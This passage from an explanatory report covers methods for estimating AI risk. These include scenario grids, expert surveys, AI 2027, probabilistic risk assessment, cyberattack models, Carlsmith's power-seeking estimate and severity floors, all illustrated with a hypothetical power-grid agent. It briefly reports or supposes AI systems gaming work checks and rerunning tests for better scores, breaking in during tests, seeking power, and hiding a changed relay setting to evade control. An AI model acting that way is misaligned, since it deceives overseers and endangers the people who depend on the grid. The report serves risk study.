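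Analysts must also rule out the combination of arrival by 2030, a gradual takeoff and a single leader, because several companies are close together now and a gradual takeoff would give them time to catch up. Any two of these values are compatible, so checking only pairs would miss the conflict. Analysts still begin with pairs because a large study has far fewer pairs than full combinations. Ten dimensions with three values each produce 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs.

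Thirteen combinations survive, which the company sorts into five groups:

| AGI arrives | Fast, one leader | Fast, a few | Fast, many | Gradual, one leader | Gradual, a few | Gradual, many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | Early sprint | Early sprint | Out | Out | Long race | Out |
| 2031–2045 | Late sprint | Late sprint | Out | Single supplier | Long race | Open market |
| After 2045 | Late sprint | Late sprint | Out | Single supplier | Long race | Open market |

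In an early sprint scenario set in 2029, an American and a Chinese company have systems far more capable than anything on sale. The grid agent is an older model whose developer now uses most of its computing power for research. The operators ran the grid without the agent a few years ago and could do so again. They worry most that a hostile government might use an unreleased system against the grid, and they have no way of knowing what such a system can do.

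In the open-market scenario, dozens of developers sell good, cheap agents by 2044, and every neighbouring grid uses one. There has been no crisis, but the last operators trained before the agent arrived have retired, and the agents arrange power flows through messages that nobody reads. A hazard analysis of the agent and its permissions could look the same in 2029 and 2044, even though the company can safely switch the agent off only in 2029.

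Now the company can test its plans:

| Future | Practise running the grid without the agent | Have another developer's model check the agent | Agree on rules for how neighbouring agents deal with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early sprint | Works, since operators still have the skill | Fails if developers stop selling their best models | Probably too slow |
| Late sprint | Works if the company has kept training people | Fails if developers stop selling their best models | Helps if the rules already exist |
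| Long race | Works if the company has kept training people | Works | Helps |
| Single supplier | Works if the company has kept training people, and gives it some bargaining power | Impossible | Little help against a flaw that every copy has |
| Open market | Works only if the company keeps hiring operators | Works unless the models share a common origin | Helps most |

The drills are useful in all five futures, but in all but the early sprint they depend on continued recruitment and training. The company might have missed this if it had planned only for the next few years, and it can act on the finding without deciding which future is most likely.

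### Kilian, Ventura and Bailey's survey

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used the method on a much larger scale. Their 14 dimensions included takeoff speed, race dynamics, safety techniques and international governance. Four had four possible values and ten had three, giving 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations.

They asked people working on AI, its risks and its governance to rate every value for likelihood and impact. They received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which respondents found harder to judge. Some average ratings, on a scale up to 100, were:

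| Value | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 88 | 45 |
| AI arms race | 86 | 67 |
| AI that seeks influence | 84 | 65 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 78 | 42 |
| Advanced AI in 20 to 40 years | 59 | 66 |
| Advanced AI in over 40 years | 34 | 43 |

The likelihoods for the three arrival dates add up to 151, so they can't be probabilities, though such ratings often appear as percentages in the paper.

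Kilian and colleagues then combined the values in pairs, averaged the two ratings, and used a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar scores. They turned the four resulting groups into stories:

| Future | What happens | Advanced AI arrives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward and AI develops slowly in many places | After about 2062 | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
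| Accelerating Change | Several centres compete and companies gain power over states | About 2042–2062 | Structural risks |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | General ability emerges from networks of modest agents | About 2042–2062 | Goals that do not match people's |
| Emergence | A fast takeoff happens outside the West during an arms race | Before 2042 | AI that seeks power |

*Shadow Intelligent Networks* is the most useful of these for the grid company because it covers smart grids and self-organising agents, where no single agent needs to be very capable. It also borrows an example of an AI that manages power for two towns and diverts electricity from a third because nobody told it not to.

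The method used to score the scenarios' likelihood is weak. Respondents rated the likelihood of AGI-level capability at 51 and of a competitive takeoff at 55, and the pair was scored at 53, the average. But a combination of two outcomes cannot be more likely than either outcome. If the ratings were probabilities of independent outcomes, their combined probability would be 28%.

Kilian and colleagues report 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones. They count 47 values, which can form only 1,081 distinct pairs before any removals. Some pairs must therefore appear more than once, and it's hard to tell how strict the consistency check was.

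Clustering by score also groups values that experts rated alike, whether or not one would lead to another. *Emergence* combines an arms race, a fast takeoff and centralised control at least partly because all three had high impact ratings. *Accelerating Change* combines intense competition with improving safety standards, a pairing that Kilian and colleagues call less intuitive. This pairing may be a product of the scoring rather than a useful surprise.

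### The Centre for Future Generations' ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, relied more on discussion than on scores to develop the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), each of which has two endings. It began with 25 factors and kept nine that were relevant to policy and reasonably independent of one another. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

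The team turned each of the nine factors into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, which gave 2⁹ = 512 combinations. They discarded pairs and triplets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten stories. Feedback from twenty outside experts and fellows led the team to revise the arms-race scenario. It had assumed that rivalry would lead to acute conflict, but one of its endings now describes a long standoff.

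Some of the discarded futures deserve another look. The team ruled out futures that combined a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China, unless there was an international agreement. It defined a narrow lead as the best American developer being less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. A Chinese developer a year ahead of everyone else would meet both conditions, so the rule removes a future that American and European planners might particularly want to consider.

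The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, exist without large-scale misuse. It considered such futures plausible but less useful for policy. An official who used this set to test a ban on open models would probably overrate the ban, because the set lacks some futures in which a ban would only do harm. One ending does include harmless open models, but they are older or smaller.

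A scenario can be wrong about the general course of AI and still identify a real hazard. In *Plateau*, a scenario from Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, progress has largely stalled by late 2026. In reality, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose faster than its earlier trend that autumn. But *Plateau* also describes agents that learn to trick the software checking their work. This resembles the Epoch experiment in which models reran nearly identical tests until chance produced a better score.

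The Centre for Future Generations also looked for conclusions that held across its scenarios. One was that rules take years to make while the technology changes in months. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass. This conclusion is persuasive for most of the scenarios but less so for the milder ending of *Plateau*, in which slower change gives most people time to adapt.

The Centre for Future Generations notes that the British government used morphological analysis for its AI scenarios for 2030. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests varying capability, ownership, safety, usage and geopolitics across scenarios. Convergence Analysis, a research group with its own scenario programme, founded an informal network in which researchers criticise one another's scenarios, and the Centre's team took part.

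### AI 2027 and its record

The most influential narrative is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. AI 2027 works forward from the present one period at a time, drawing on trends, war games and comments from outside experts. It comes with separate forecasts of subjects such as computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, had written a similar story in 2021 called *What 2026 looks like*.

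In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research while competing with China. OpenBrain then finds evidence that its newest model is misaligned. In one ending, the company keeps racing China and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down and builds a model it can control.

The story's account of the speed of AI research in 2025 and 2026 has held up fairly well. OpenBrain's best model can double the pace of the company's algorithmic progress by about the end of 2026, and METR's November estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was also about a doubling. The match is looser than it looks because METR's estimate has a wide range and includes causes other than AI assistance.

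Other parts of AI 2027 match events less well. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, whereas in 2026 the record on Epoch's index passed from OpenAI to Anthropic within about two months. The scenario also has nothing like that year's break-ins by models under test. A grid company that had relied only on AI 2027 would have been well prepared for fast progress but not for reckless behaviour by models that were simply trying to finish a task.

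AI 2027's success so far is also limited evidence about its later chapters, which depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog of Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, calls this one of the biggest blank spots in its model of the future. Self-improvement could stall for lack of computing power, or progress could become extremely fast.

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), an essay from the AI Futures Project, describes AI 2027 as a "descriptive forecast", so it is fair to judge the story by its accuracy. The group planned to use its next scenario to recommend how the US government should act, partly to stress-test its own policy proposals. Stress-testing a proposal this way means trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. According to the essay, many proposals for dealing with AGI run into difficulties when someone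 tries to write that story.

For example, a regulator might propose that whenever an agent causes a serious incident, every grid company must suspend the same model within an hour. In a scenario set during a heatwave in 2035, this rule makes fifty companies switch off their agents on the same afternoon, and half of them no longer have enough operators to run the grid without them. The regulator would need to add a staffing requirement or stagger the suspensions.

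Other writers have responded to AI 2027 with different scenarios. Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025), in *A Medium Scenario*, describe serious dangers from AI that falls short of superintelligence. They expected to get details wrong and wanted to identify threats to prepare for. The Foresight Institute published two further pathways to widen a debate focused on a few well-known trajectories.

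### Vividness, shared errors and ranking

A detailed story tends to seem more probable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. If a narrative has twelve turning points, and each has an 85% chance of following from the ones before, the chance that everything happens as written is 0.85¹², or about 14%. Readers who find each step convincing may still believe the whole story. Writers can reduce this effect by publishing alternative endings, but AI 2027's two endings share everything up to the choice OpenBrain faces.

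Surveying more experts doesn't necessarily help, because they can all be wrong in the same direction. Kilian and colleagues placed advanced AI after about 2042 in three of their four futures, and considered the other the least likely. The forecasters discussed earlier now expect advanced AI within a few years. In the survey, people new to AI safety gave widely scattered ratings while experts stayed closer to the average, which could mean that the experts knew more or that they had read the same things.

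Separate exercises may not be independent either. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project advised the Centre for Future Generations, which also used AI 2027's projections as an upper bound for computing power. If both projects predict rapid growth in compute, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) replaces the human panel with simulated experts. They fill in a matrix of how each factor influences the others, and an algorithm finds the consistent pathways. Asking about influences improves on averaging separate ratings. But if all the simulated experts run on one model, they may share blind spots, as the grid company's two AI checkers did.

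Scenarios also provide no ranking by likelihood or importance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that analysts have few systematic ways to assign probabilities to scenarios or compare their importance, which makes it hard to use them for setting priorities. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously.

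Defenders of the method reply that it is meant to test plans. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for even if they think it improbable. They advise choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, and warn against planning around comfortable ones. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and counter adversaries' AI-enabled military capabilities, whatever course AGI takes.

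This reply works well when a plan helps in every future, as the grid company's drills do. It also answers the complaint that a scenario is improbable, since an unlikely scenario can still reveal a weakness in a plan. It is less convincing when there isn't enough money for every plan. Suppose the company can afford either a second developer's model as a checker or a long negotiation to reach an agreement with its neighbours. The checker is better in a long race if attacks and errors by the company's own agent are the main problem, and the agreement is better in an open market. To choose sensibly, the company needs at least a rough idea of how likely each future is and how much harm each plan would prevent.

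## Estimating the size of a risk

To choose between a second checker and an agreement with its neighbours, the grid company has to compare how much harm each would prevent, and for that it needs numbers or at least ranges. Analysts usually get them by breaking a path to harm into steps. They estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, multiply the probabilities, and multiply the result by the size of the harm. For three steps A, B and C:

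P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The word "given" makes a large difference because intruders who have already broken into the grid's control systems are probably more skilled than average, and so more likely to get past the relays. An analyst who uses the average intruder's chance will underestimate the total.

The estimate of harm needs to be a distribution, because most blackouts are short and a few last for weeks. A common choice is a distribution based on an expert's minimum, most likely and maximum figures, with an average that gives the most likely figure four times the weight of each of the others. If a regional blackout would cost at least $0.4 billion, most likely $1 billion and at most $7.6 billion, the average is (0.4 + 4 × 1 + 7.6)/6, or $2 billion, which is twice the most likely cost.

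The analyst also records where each number came from. For example, they might estimate that intruders have a 10% chance of reaching important controls because hired testers managed it in two of 20 attempts. They should note that the testers had two weeks, while a criminal group could take months.

### One uncertain input in the grid estimate

The next table estimates the yearly loss from attacks on the grid. The numbers are invented, and each range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

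| Input | Low | Middle | High | Expected yearly loss if only this input varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | $1m to $4m |
| Chance that intruders reach important controls | 5% | 10% | 20% | $1m to $4m |
| Chance that the relays and operators then fail to contain the damage | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | $0.2m to $20m |
| Average cost of a blackout | $1bn | $2bn | $4bn | $1m to $4m |

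The middle values give an expected loss of $2 million a year. If the four inputs are independent and lognormally distributed, the 90% range for the loss is about $150,000 to $27 million. Lognormal distributions suit quantities whose estimates could be too high or too low by some factor.

Nearly all of that spread comes from the third row. Even if the company learned the other three inputs exactly, the range would still be $0.2 million to $20 million. If it instead narrowed only the third input, to between 0.5% and 2%, the range would shrink to between $0.5 million and $8 million. Better statistics on attackers would barely help, so the company should spend its time finding out how well the relays would hold, and especially whether the agent's help with their settings has weakened them.

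Using ranges also raises the estimated average loss. Multiplying the middle values gives $2 million a year, but the mean is about $7 million because the high values are much further from the middle than the low ones. A safeguard that removed the whole risk for $4 million a year would therefore look wasteful if judged by the middle values, even though it costs less than the mean loss.

### Scenarios and numbers developed apart

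An estimate like this needs both a description of the path to harm and numbers for its steps. Touzet and colleagues found that most work on AI risk treats the two separately. Public scenarios often come without numbers, and public numbers are mostly test scores, which measure what a model can do, not how often people would be hurt. A model's score on simulated power engineering could inform the second or third row of the table, but a risk estimate also needs other inputs.

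They also found that people tend to quantify whatever they can measure, instead of using the scenario to decide which numbers matter. For the grid, that would mean counting attempted break-ins carefully and guessing about the relays, when the relays need the more careful estimate. They recommend building the scenario first, including its dependencies, and designing it so that someone can put numbers on it.

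### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear and aerospace engineers have long used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate both the likelihood and the severity of chains of events. They can often start from the known failure rates of parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to apply PRA to general-purpose AI, which cannot be divided into parts with known failure rates. They provide a spreadsheet workbook that guides assessors through the method.

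The assessor starts from a taxonomy of four broad categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do, and where harm would fall. Each category divides over several levels into individual hazards, and the assessor adds hazards specific to the system. For each aspect of the system, the assessor asks what would become possible if that aspect alone rose to its highest plausible level. They also ask what harm could come from the system's strengths, from its weaknesses, and from the combination of the two. For example, the grid agent might recommend a wrong relay setting because it misunderstands the grid, then explain the setting so well that the engineer approves it.

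The assessor then traces paths in both directions. Working forwards, they might start from the agent's access to staff email. A planted message gives the agent false information about a power line, it schedules too much power, and the line fails. Working backwards, they might start from a hospital that loses power for a week. The blackout lasts that long because the company stopped its drills, so nobody can restart the grid without the agent. A forward search through the agent's abilities could easily miss this path, because the agent does nothing wrong in it. Wisakanto and colleagues also list ways harm can grow between steps, such as many small harms adding up or many organisations relying on the same model.

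Each path gets a severity level and a likelihood level. The six severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for other harms, such as those to money, jobs and the environment. These thresholds come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270) and rounding. The levels therefore get wider as harm grows, which is meant to reflect how large harms cascade through society. Most likelihood levels span a factor of ten.

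Wide bands are a sensible way to avoid false precision, but they can still hide uncertainty. In the grid example, a $2 billion blackout falls in the second severity level, and its likelihood has a 90% range from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 80 a year, which spans four likelihood levels. An assessor who recorded only a single middle level would leave out the most important finding, which is how uncertain the likelihood is. To prevent this, the method requires assessors to record the evidence, the assumptions and how sensitive the result is to them.

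When several people assess a system, they first make their estimates separately, then compare their reasoning wherever the estimates differ widely. They take the highest estimate left after that discussion as the final one. This guards against complacency, but it also means adding another assessor can raise the result and never lower it.

The final report card converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9 and shows the highest for each group of aspects. Showing the highest level instead of an average keeps a single high-risk path visible. However, if the highest level is 5, the result is the same whether one path or twenty reach it, so readers also need the accompanying table that counts the scenarios.

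There was little evidence from use when the paper came out. Specialists from other high-risk fields reviewed the method and liked that it breaks scenarios into steps, records uncertainty and works in both directions. They also asked for exercises to calibrate assessors beforehand. The workbook was an early version in its first user tests, and Wisakanto and colleagues still planned to publish case studies. The reviews suggest that the structure is useful to practitioners, but they don't show whether two teams assessing the same model would arrive at similar numbers, which would be fairly easy to test.

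### Models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Cybercrime is better suited to testing numerical estimates because it already happens often. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's top cyber unit. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes their method in full.

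They first estimate the risk if AI gave attackers no real help. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, their rough figures are 10 groups, 200 attempts per group, a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. That comes to about $102 million a year. They could check the model against reported ransom payments. Scaled up to all such criminals, it implies around $600 million a year in payments, compared with a reported worldwide total of $813 million for 2024.

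To account for AI, they used two benchmarks, one made of hacking exercises and the other of real software flaws. Experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve a given task. Some of the links between tasks and factors are weak. The estimated size of a ransom, for example, depends on scores in the hacking exercises, although Murray and colleagues say that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

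They also had to adjust the scores to fit the model, which requires a single "hardest task solved". The best result they had on the second benchmark came from a system that solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. They added the five ranks to get 113, noted that the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated the system as one that could solve the fourteen easiest tasks. This is a reasonable compromise, but the real system solved only two of those fourteen tasks, along with three harder ones.

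Nine human experts made estimates for the ransomware model just described. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. A computer then drew thousands of samples from the experts' ranges. It used one expert's answers at a time, so that someone pessimistic about one factor stayed pessimistic about the rest.

With the AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine models, most for amateur phishing. They were significantly higher still with an AI able to solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained the increase across the models.

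In the other two models, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to *reduce* the risk. The simulated experts argued that current tools could hinder a skilled attacker, but part of the drop was statistical, because their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. In the blackout example, lowering the highest plausible cost from $7.6 billion to $3 billion without changing the most likely cost would reduce the average, with no improvement in safety, from $2 billion to about $1.2 billion.

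The simulated experts probably also underestimated the risk. On the one model that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human experts', but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. The other eight results may well be too low for the same reason.

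Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions raise the estimates, but leaving out entirely new kinds of attack lowers them. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The AI they call "current" is more than a year old, and OpenAI has since released a model at its own critical threshold for cybersecurity, so the results for an AI that solves every task are probably closer to the present risk.

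### What experts can and cannot supply

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get estimates from people who know a subject. Murray and colleagues asked each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The experts gave reasons, discussed one another's answers in an online workshop, and then estimated again on their own.

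This works well for finding out why people disagree. Suppose one grid engineer puts the chance that the relays and operators fail at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. Discussion might reveal that the first engineer assumes the agent cannot influence the relay settings. The company could check that in an afternoon, which would narrow the range in the third row of the table. Experts also know unpublished details about individual steps, such as how long it takes to restart a power station by hand.

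Expert elicitation can't replace a record of past cases. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study in the same line of work, points out that the US nuclear regulator uses the method successfully and argues that AI risk assessment has to rely on it at first because it lacks precedents. The comparison is only partly fair, because nuclear experts can draw on decades of experience running reactors, while nobody can check an estimate of the chance that an AI escapes human control.

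The cyber study also shows how uneven expert estimates can be. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and nine took part. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they had ignored the baseline. Experts might be expected to give wider ranges when their answers are further from everyone else's. Some did, but for others the correlation between distance and width was close to zero. This correlation tests consistency rather than accuracy, since the whole group could still be wrong.

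Very small probabilities are even harder to estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues note that people have trouble telling one low probability from another, and few experts could explain why they chose 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 10,000. It is usually better to ask experts about a step that has happened before, or resembles something that has, than about the whole catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's six conditions

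The best-known attempt to estimate an unprecedented AI risk in this way is Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it was that misaligned AI would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He split the question into six conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones held.

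| Condition | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that does but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
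| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the total as about 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Small changes to the estimates can more than double the result. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five estimates gives 12%, and subtracting ten from each gives 1.8%, so two people who broadly agreed about every condition could differ more than sixfold on the total. The first condition also looks far more likely now than it did in 2021. Raising only that estimate to 98% gives 7.7%, but an earlier arrival would leave less time for safety work, which should raise some of the later estimates.

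The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that splitting an event into many stages tends to make it seem less likely than it is, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages to winning the Republican nomination and gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, or about 2% overall. But a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. People also hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and forget that the event could happen by a route that skips a stage.

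In Carlsmith's defence, the multiplication is correct for any number of stages as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. His probabilities are meant to be, and one of them is 95%. The fallacy lies in how people estimate the probabilities, and they can check for it by estimating the total directly or by calculating the chance of *avoiding* catastrophe instead. If avoiding it requires six things to go right, each with an 80% chance, they all go right only 26% of the time, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 74%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes roughly this view in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), where he argues that there are many separate ways to fail.

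The reversed argument has the same weakness. A company careful enough to get the first few things right will probably get the others right too, and one failure may not be fatal. So neither form is neutral, but someone who gets 5% from one and 74% from the other has learned that their estimates contradict each other and can look for the step responsible.

Carlsmith's total is also too low if read as the risk from AI as a whole, because his six conditions leave out terrorists who use AI to make a weapon, the gradual loss of control described earlier, and anything after 2070. If those other routes had a separate 3% chance of ending in catastrophe, the combined figure would be about 8%. This objection applies to people who quote his number as the risk from AI more than to Carlsmith, who was asking about one route. A narrow question is also easier to argue about, because critics can say exactly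 which condition they reject.

### When a bound or a comparison is better

Analysts can sometimes avoid estimating a probability. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilities with deterministic guarantees, which rule out certain unacceptable events by design. They think advanced AI needs such guarantees too and, because today's models are too opaque to provide them, call for research into models whose safety developers can prove.

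The grid company can already get some guarantees from the agent's surroundings. If the agent has no connection to the relay settings, it can't change them directly, however capable or deceptive it is. The company doesn't need to estimate a probability for that path, though it still needs to estimate how likely the agent is to persuade an engineer to make the change.

An upper bound is useful when one step is well understood, because a chain of events can't be more likely than its least likely step. Tests can provide such a bound, as the 3,000 simulated decisions did earlier, but only for fairly common failures. Aviation standards can require a catastrophic failure to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours (some 340,000 years) without such a failure, so engineers rely instead on what they know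 about the parts.

Comparing safeguards is often enough to choose between them, because the unknown factors cancel. Suppose stronger identity checks would halve the chance that intruders reach important controls, while keeping the agent away from the relays would cut containment failures by 80%. The second safeguard prevents more loss whatever the true values in the table are. Murray and colleagues likewise consider their results more useful for setting priorities than as absolute figures. The approach fails for attacks that nobody has attempted yet, because their current rate is zero and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero.

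A comparison also doesn't show whether the better safeguard is worth its price. To decide that, the company can work out the probability of a blackout at which its decision would change. If keeping the agent away from the relays costs $1 million a year and prevents 80% of blackouts, each of which would cost $2 billion, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of a blackout is above 1 in 1,600. The experts then only have to say whether they think the risk is above or below that threshold. Their middle estimate of 1 in 1,000 is above it, but part of their range is below, so the company would still want to test the relays first if it could do so quickly and cheaply.

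## Ranking risks, setting cut-offs and revising them

The break-even probability helps the grid company judge one safeguard at a time. The company also has to decide which risks in its register to work on first, which to drop, and when to review the register. It could rank risks by probability times severity, ignore every harm below a fixed size (a severity floor), or keep only the risks that meet every condition on a list. These rules often lead to different priorities.

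### Expected loss and probability limits

The figures in this table are invented, apart from the regional blackout, which comes from the estimate in the previous section.

| Failure | Yearly chance | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line burns out because a maintenance record is missing | 1 in 2 | $10 million | $5 million |
| An attack blacks out the region for two days | 1 in 1,000 | $2 billion | $2 million |
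| One attack blacks out fifty grids that use the same agent | 1 in 50,000 | $100 billion | $2 million |

The burnt-out line ranks first by expected loss, and the two blackouts tie. That ranking helps in deciding how much money to set aside for repairs. It probably understates the fifty-grid attack, because neighbouring grids normally lend each other power and repair crews, and they couldn't if they were all dark. Counting deaths instead of dollars would move the burnt-out line to the bottom, and a floor of $1 billion would remove it from the analysis.

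Some older industries set a limit on how likely a given harm may be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the British nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The result depends on whether the analyst measures the risk to one person or to the whole population. If a blackout that kills 60 of the region's four million people happens once in 1,000 years, each person's yearly chance of dying this way is about 1 in 67 million. This is far below the lower limit, but a regulator might still refuse to accept an event that kills 60 people at once.

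AI developers rarely set such limits. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. They usually account for the size of the harm by setting a minimum severity.

### The floors in OpenAI's framework and SB 53

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, covers only "severe harm". It defines this as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars.

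California chose a much lower cut-off in SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Since January 2026, the most advanced developers have had to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. Assembly analysts also summarised an earlier version of the bill, which set the number at more than 100 people.

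*Landmark laws for AI transparency*, from the United States Studies Centre, lists four kinds of model conduct that also count: helping to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conducting a cyberattack; doing something that would be a crime if a human did it; and evading the control of its developer or user.

To compare the two floors, suppose a two-day regional blackout kills 60 people, seriously injures 200 and costs $2 billion, including $300 million in property damage. The other figures in the table are also invented.

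| Failure | Harm | Above SB 53's floor? | Above OpenAI's floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line burns out | $10 million, nobody hurt | No | No |
| A criminal group's AI agent breaks in and blacks out the region for two days | 260 dead or seriously injured | Yes, as a cyberattack | No |
| The grid agent hides a changed relay setting, which causes the same blackout | 260 dead or seriously injured | Yes, as evading control | No |
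| The grid agent causes the same blackout by an honest mistake | 260 dead or seriously injured | Large enough, but probably not listed conduct | No |
| An AI-run attack blacks out the region for three weeks | 3,000 dead, $40 billion | Yes | Yes, because of the deaths |
| An AI-run attack blacks out fifty grids for two days | 13,000 dead or seriously injured, $100 billion | Yes | Yes, because of the casualties |
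| After ten years, nobody can run the grid without the agent | None on any particular day | No, since there is no single incident | Not until a failure follows |

The three middling blackouts do identical damage, but California's definition treats the honest mistake differently from the other two. It also counts property damage, whereas OpenAI counts economic damage. Most of the $2 billion in damage from a two-day blackout is lost business, so the blackout might not meet California's monetary threshold if nobody were hurt. OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, which would take a hundred such blackouts to reach.

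A grid company that copied OpenAI's floor would therefore leave out most of the disasters it exists to prevent. OpenAI reasonably sets the floor this high to make sure the worst risks get enough attention, and it handles lesser harms through other policies. But any single floor treats harms just above and just below it very differently. Google DeepMind reduced this problem in April 2026 by adding its tracked levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

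OpenAI now uses two severity floors. In May 2026 it announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). The risks it covers include those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the company's own policy for the most serious risks. A two-day blackout could therefore fall within OpenAI's legal duties but outside the policy it uses to decide whether to halt development.

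### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for capabilities that meet five conditions. It tests for these capabilities at each covered release and prepares safeguards in advance. The table applies the conditions to two dangers on the grid.

| Condition | What OpenAI requires | AI-assisted attacks on grids | Dependence on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm | Met | Met |
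| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Met, by tests of hacking ability | Not met by testing the model |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that reaches the floor | Met, if several grids fail | Possibly met |
| Net new | An outcome that was out of reach, at that scale or cost or for that actor, with the tools of 2021 | Met for a small criminal group | Met |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can undo | Met | Not instantaneous, but perhaps irremediable |

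When an analyst multiplies probability by severity, a very large harm can make up for a low probability. If a risk must instead meet all five conditions on a list, a danger that clearly meets only four is not tracked, however large the harm. The list has an advantage for a company under commercial pressure, because anyone who wants to drop a risk has to name the condition it fails.

OpenAI tracks three categories under these rules: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, for models that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" threshold, for models that could open an unprecedented route. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development.

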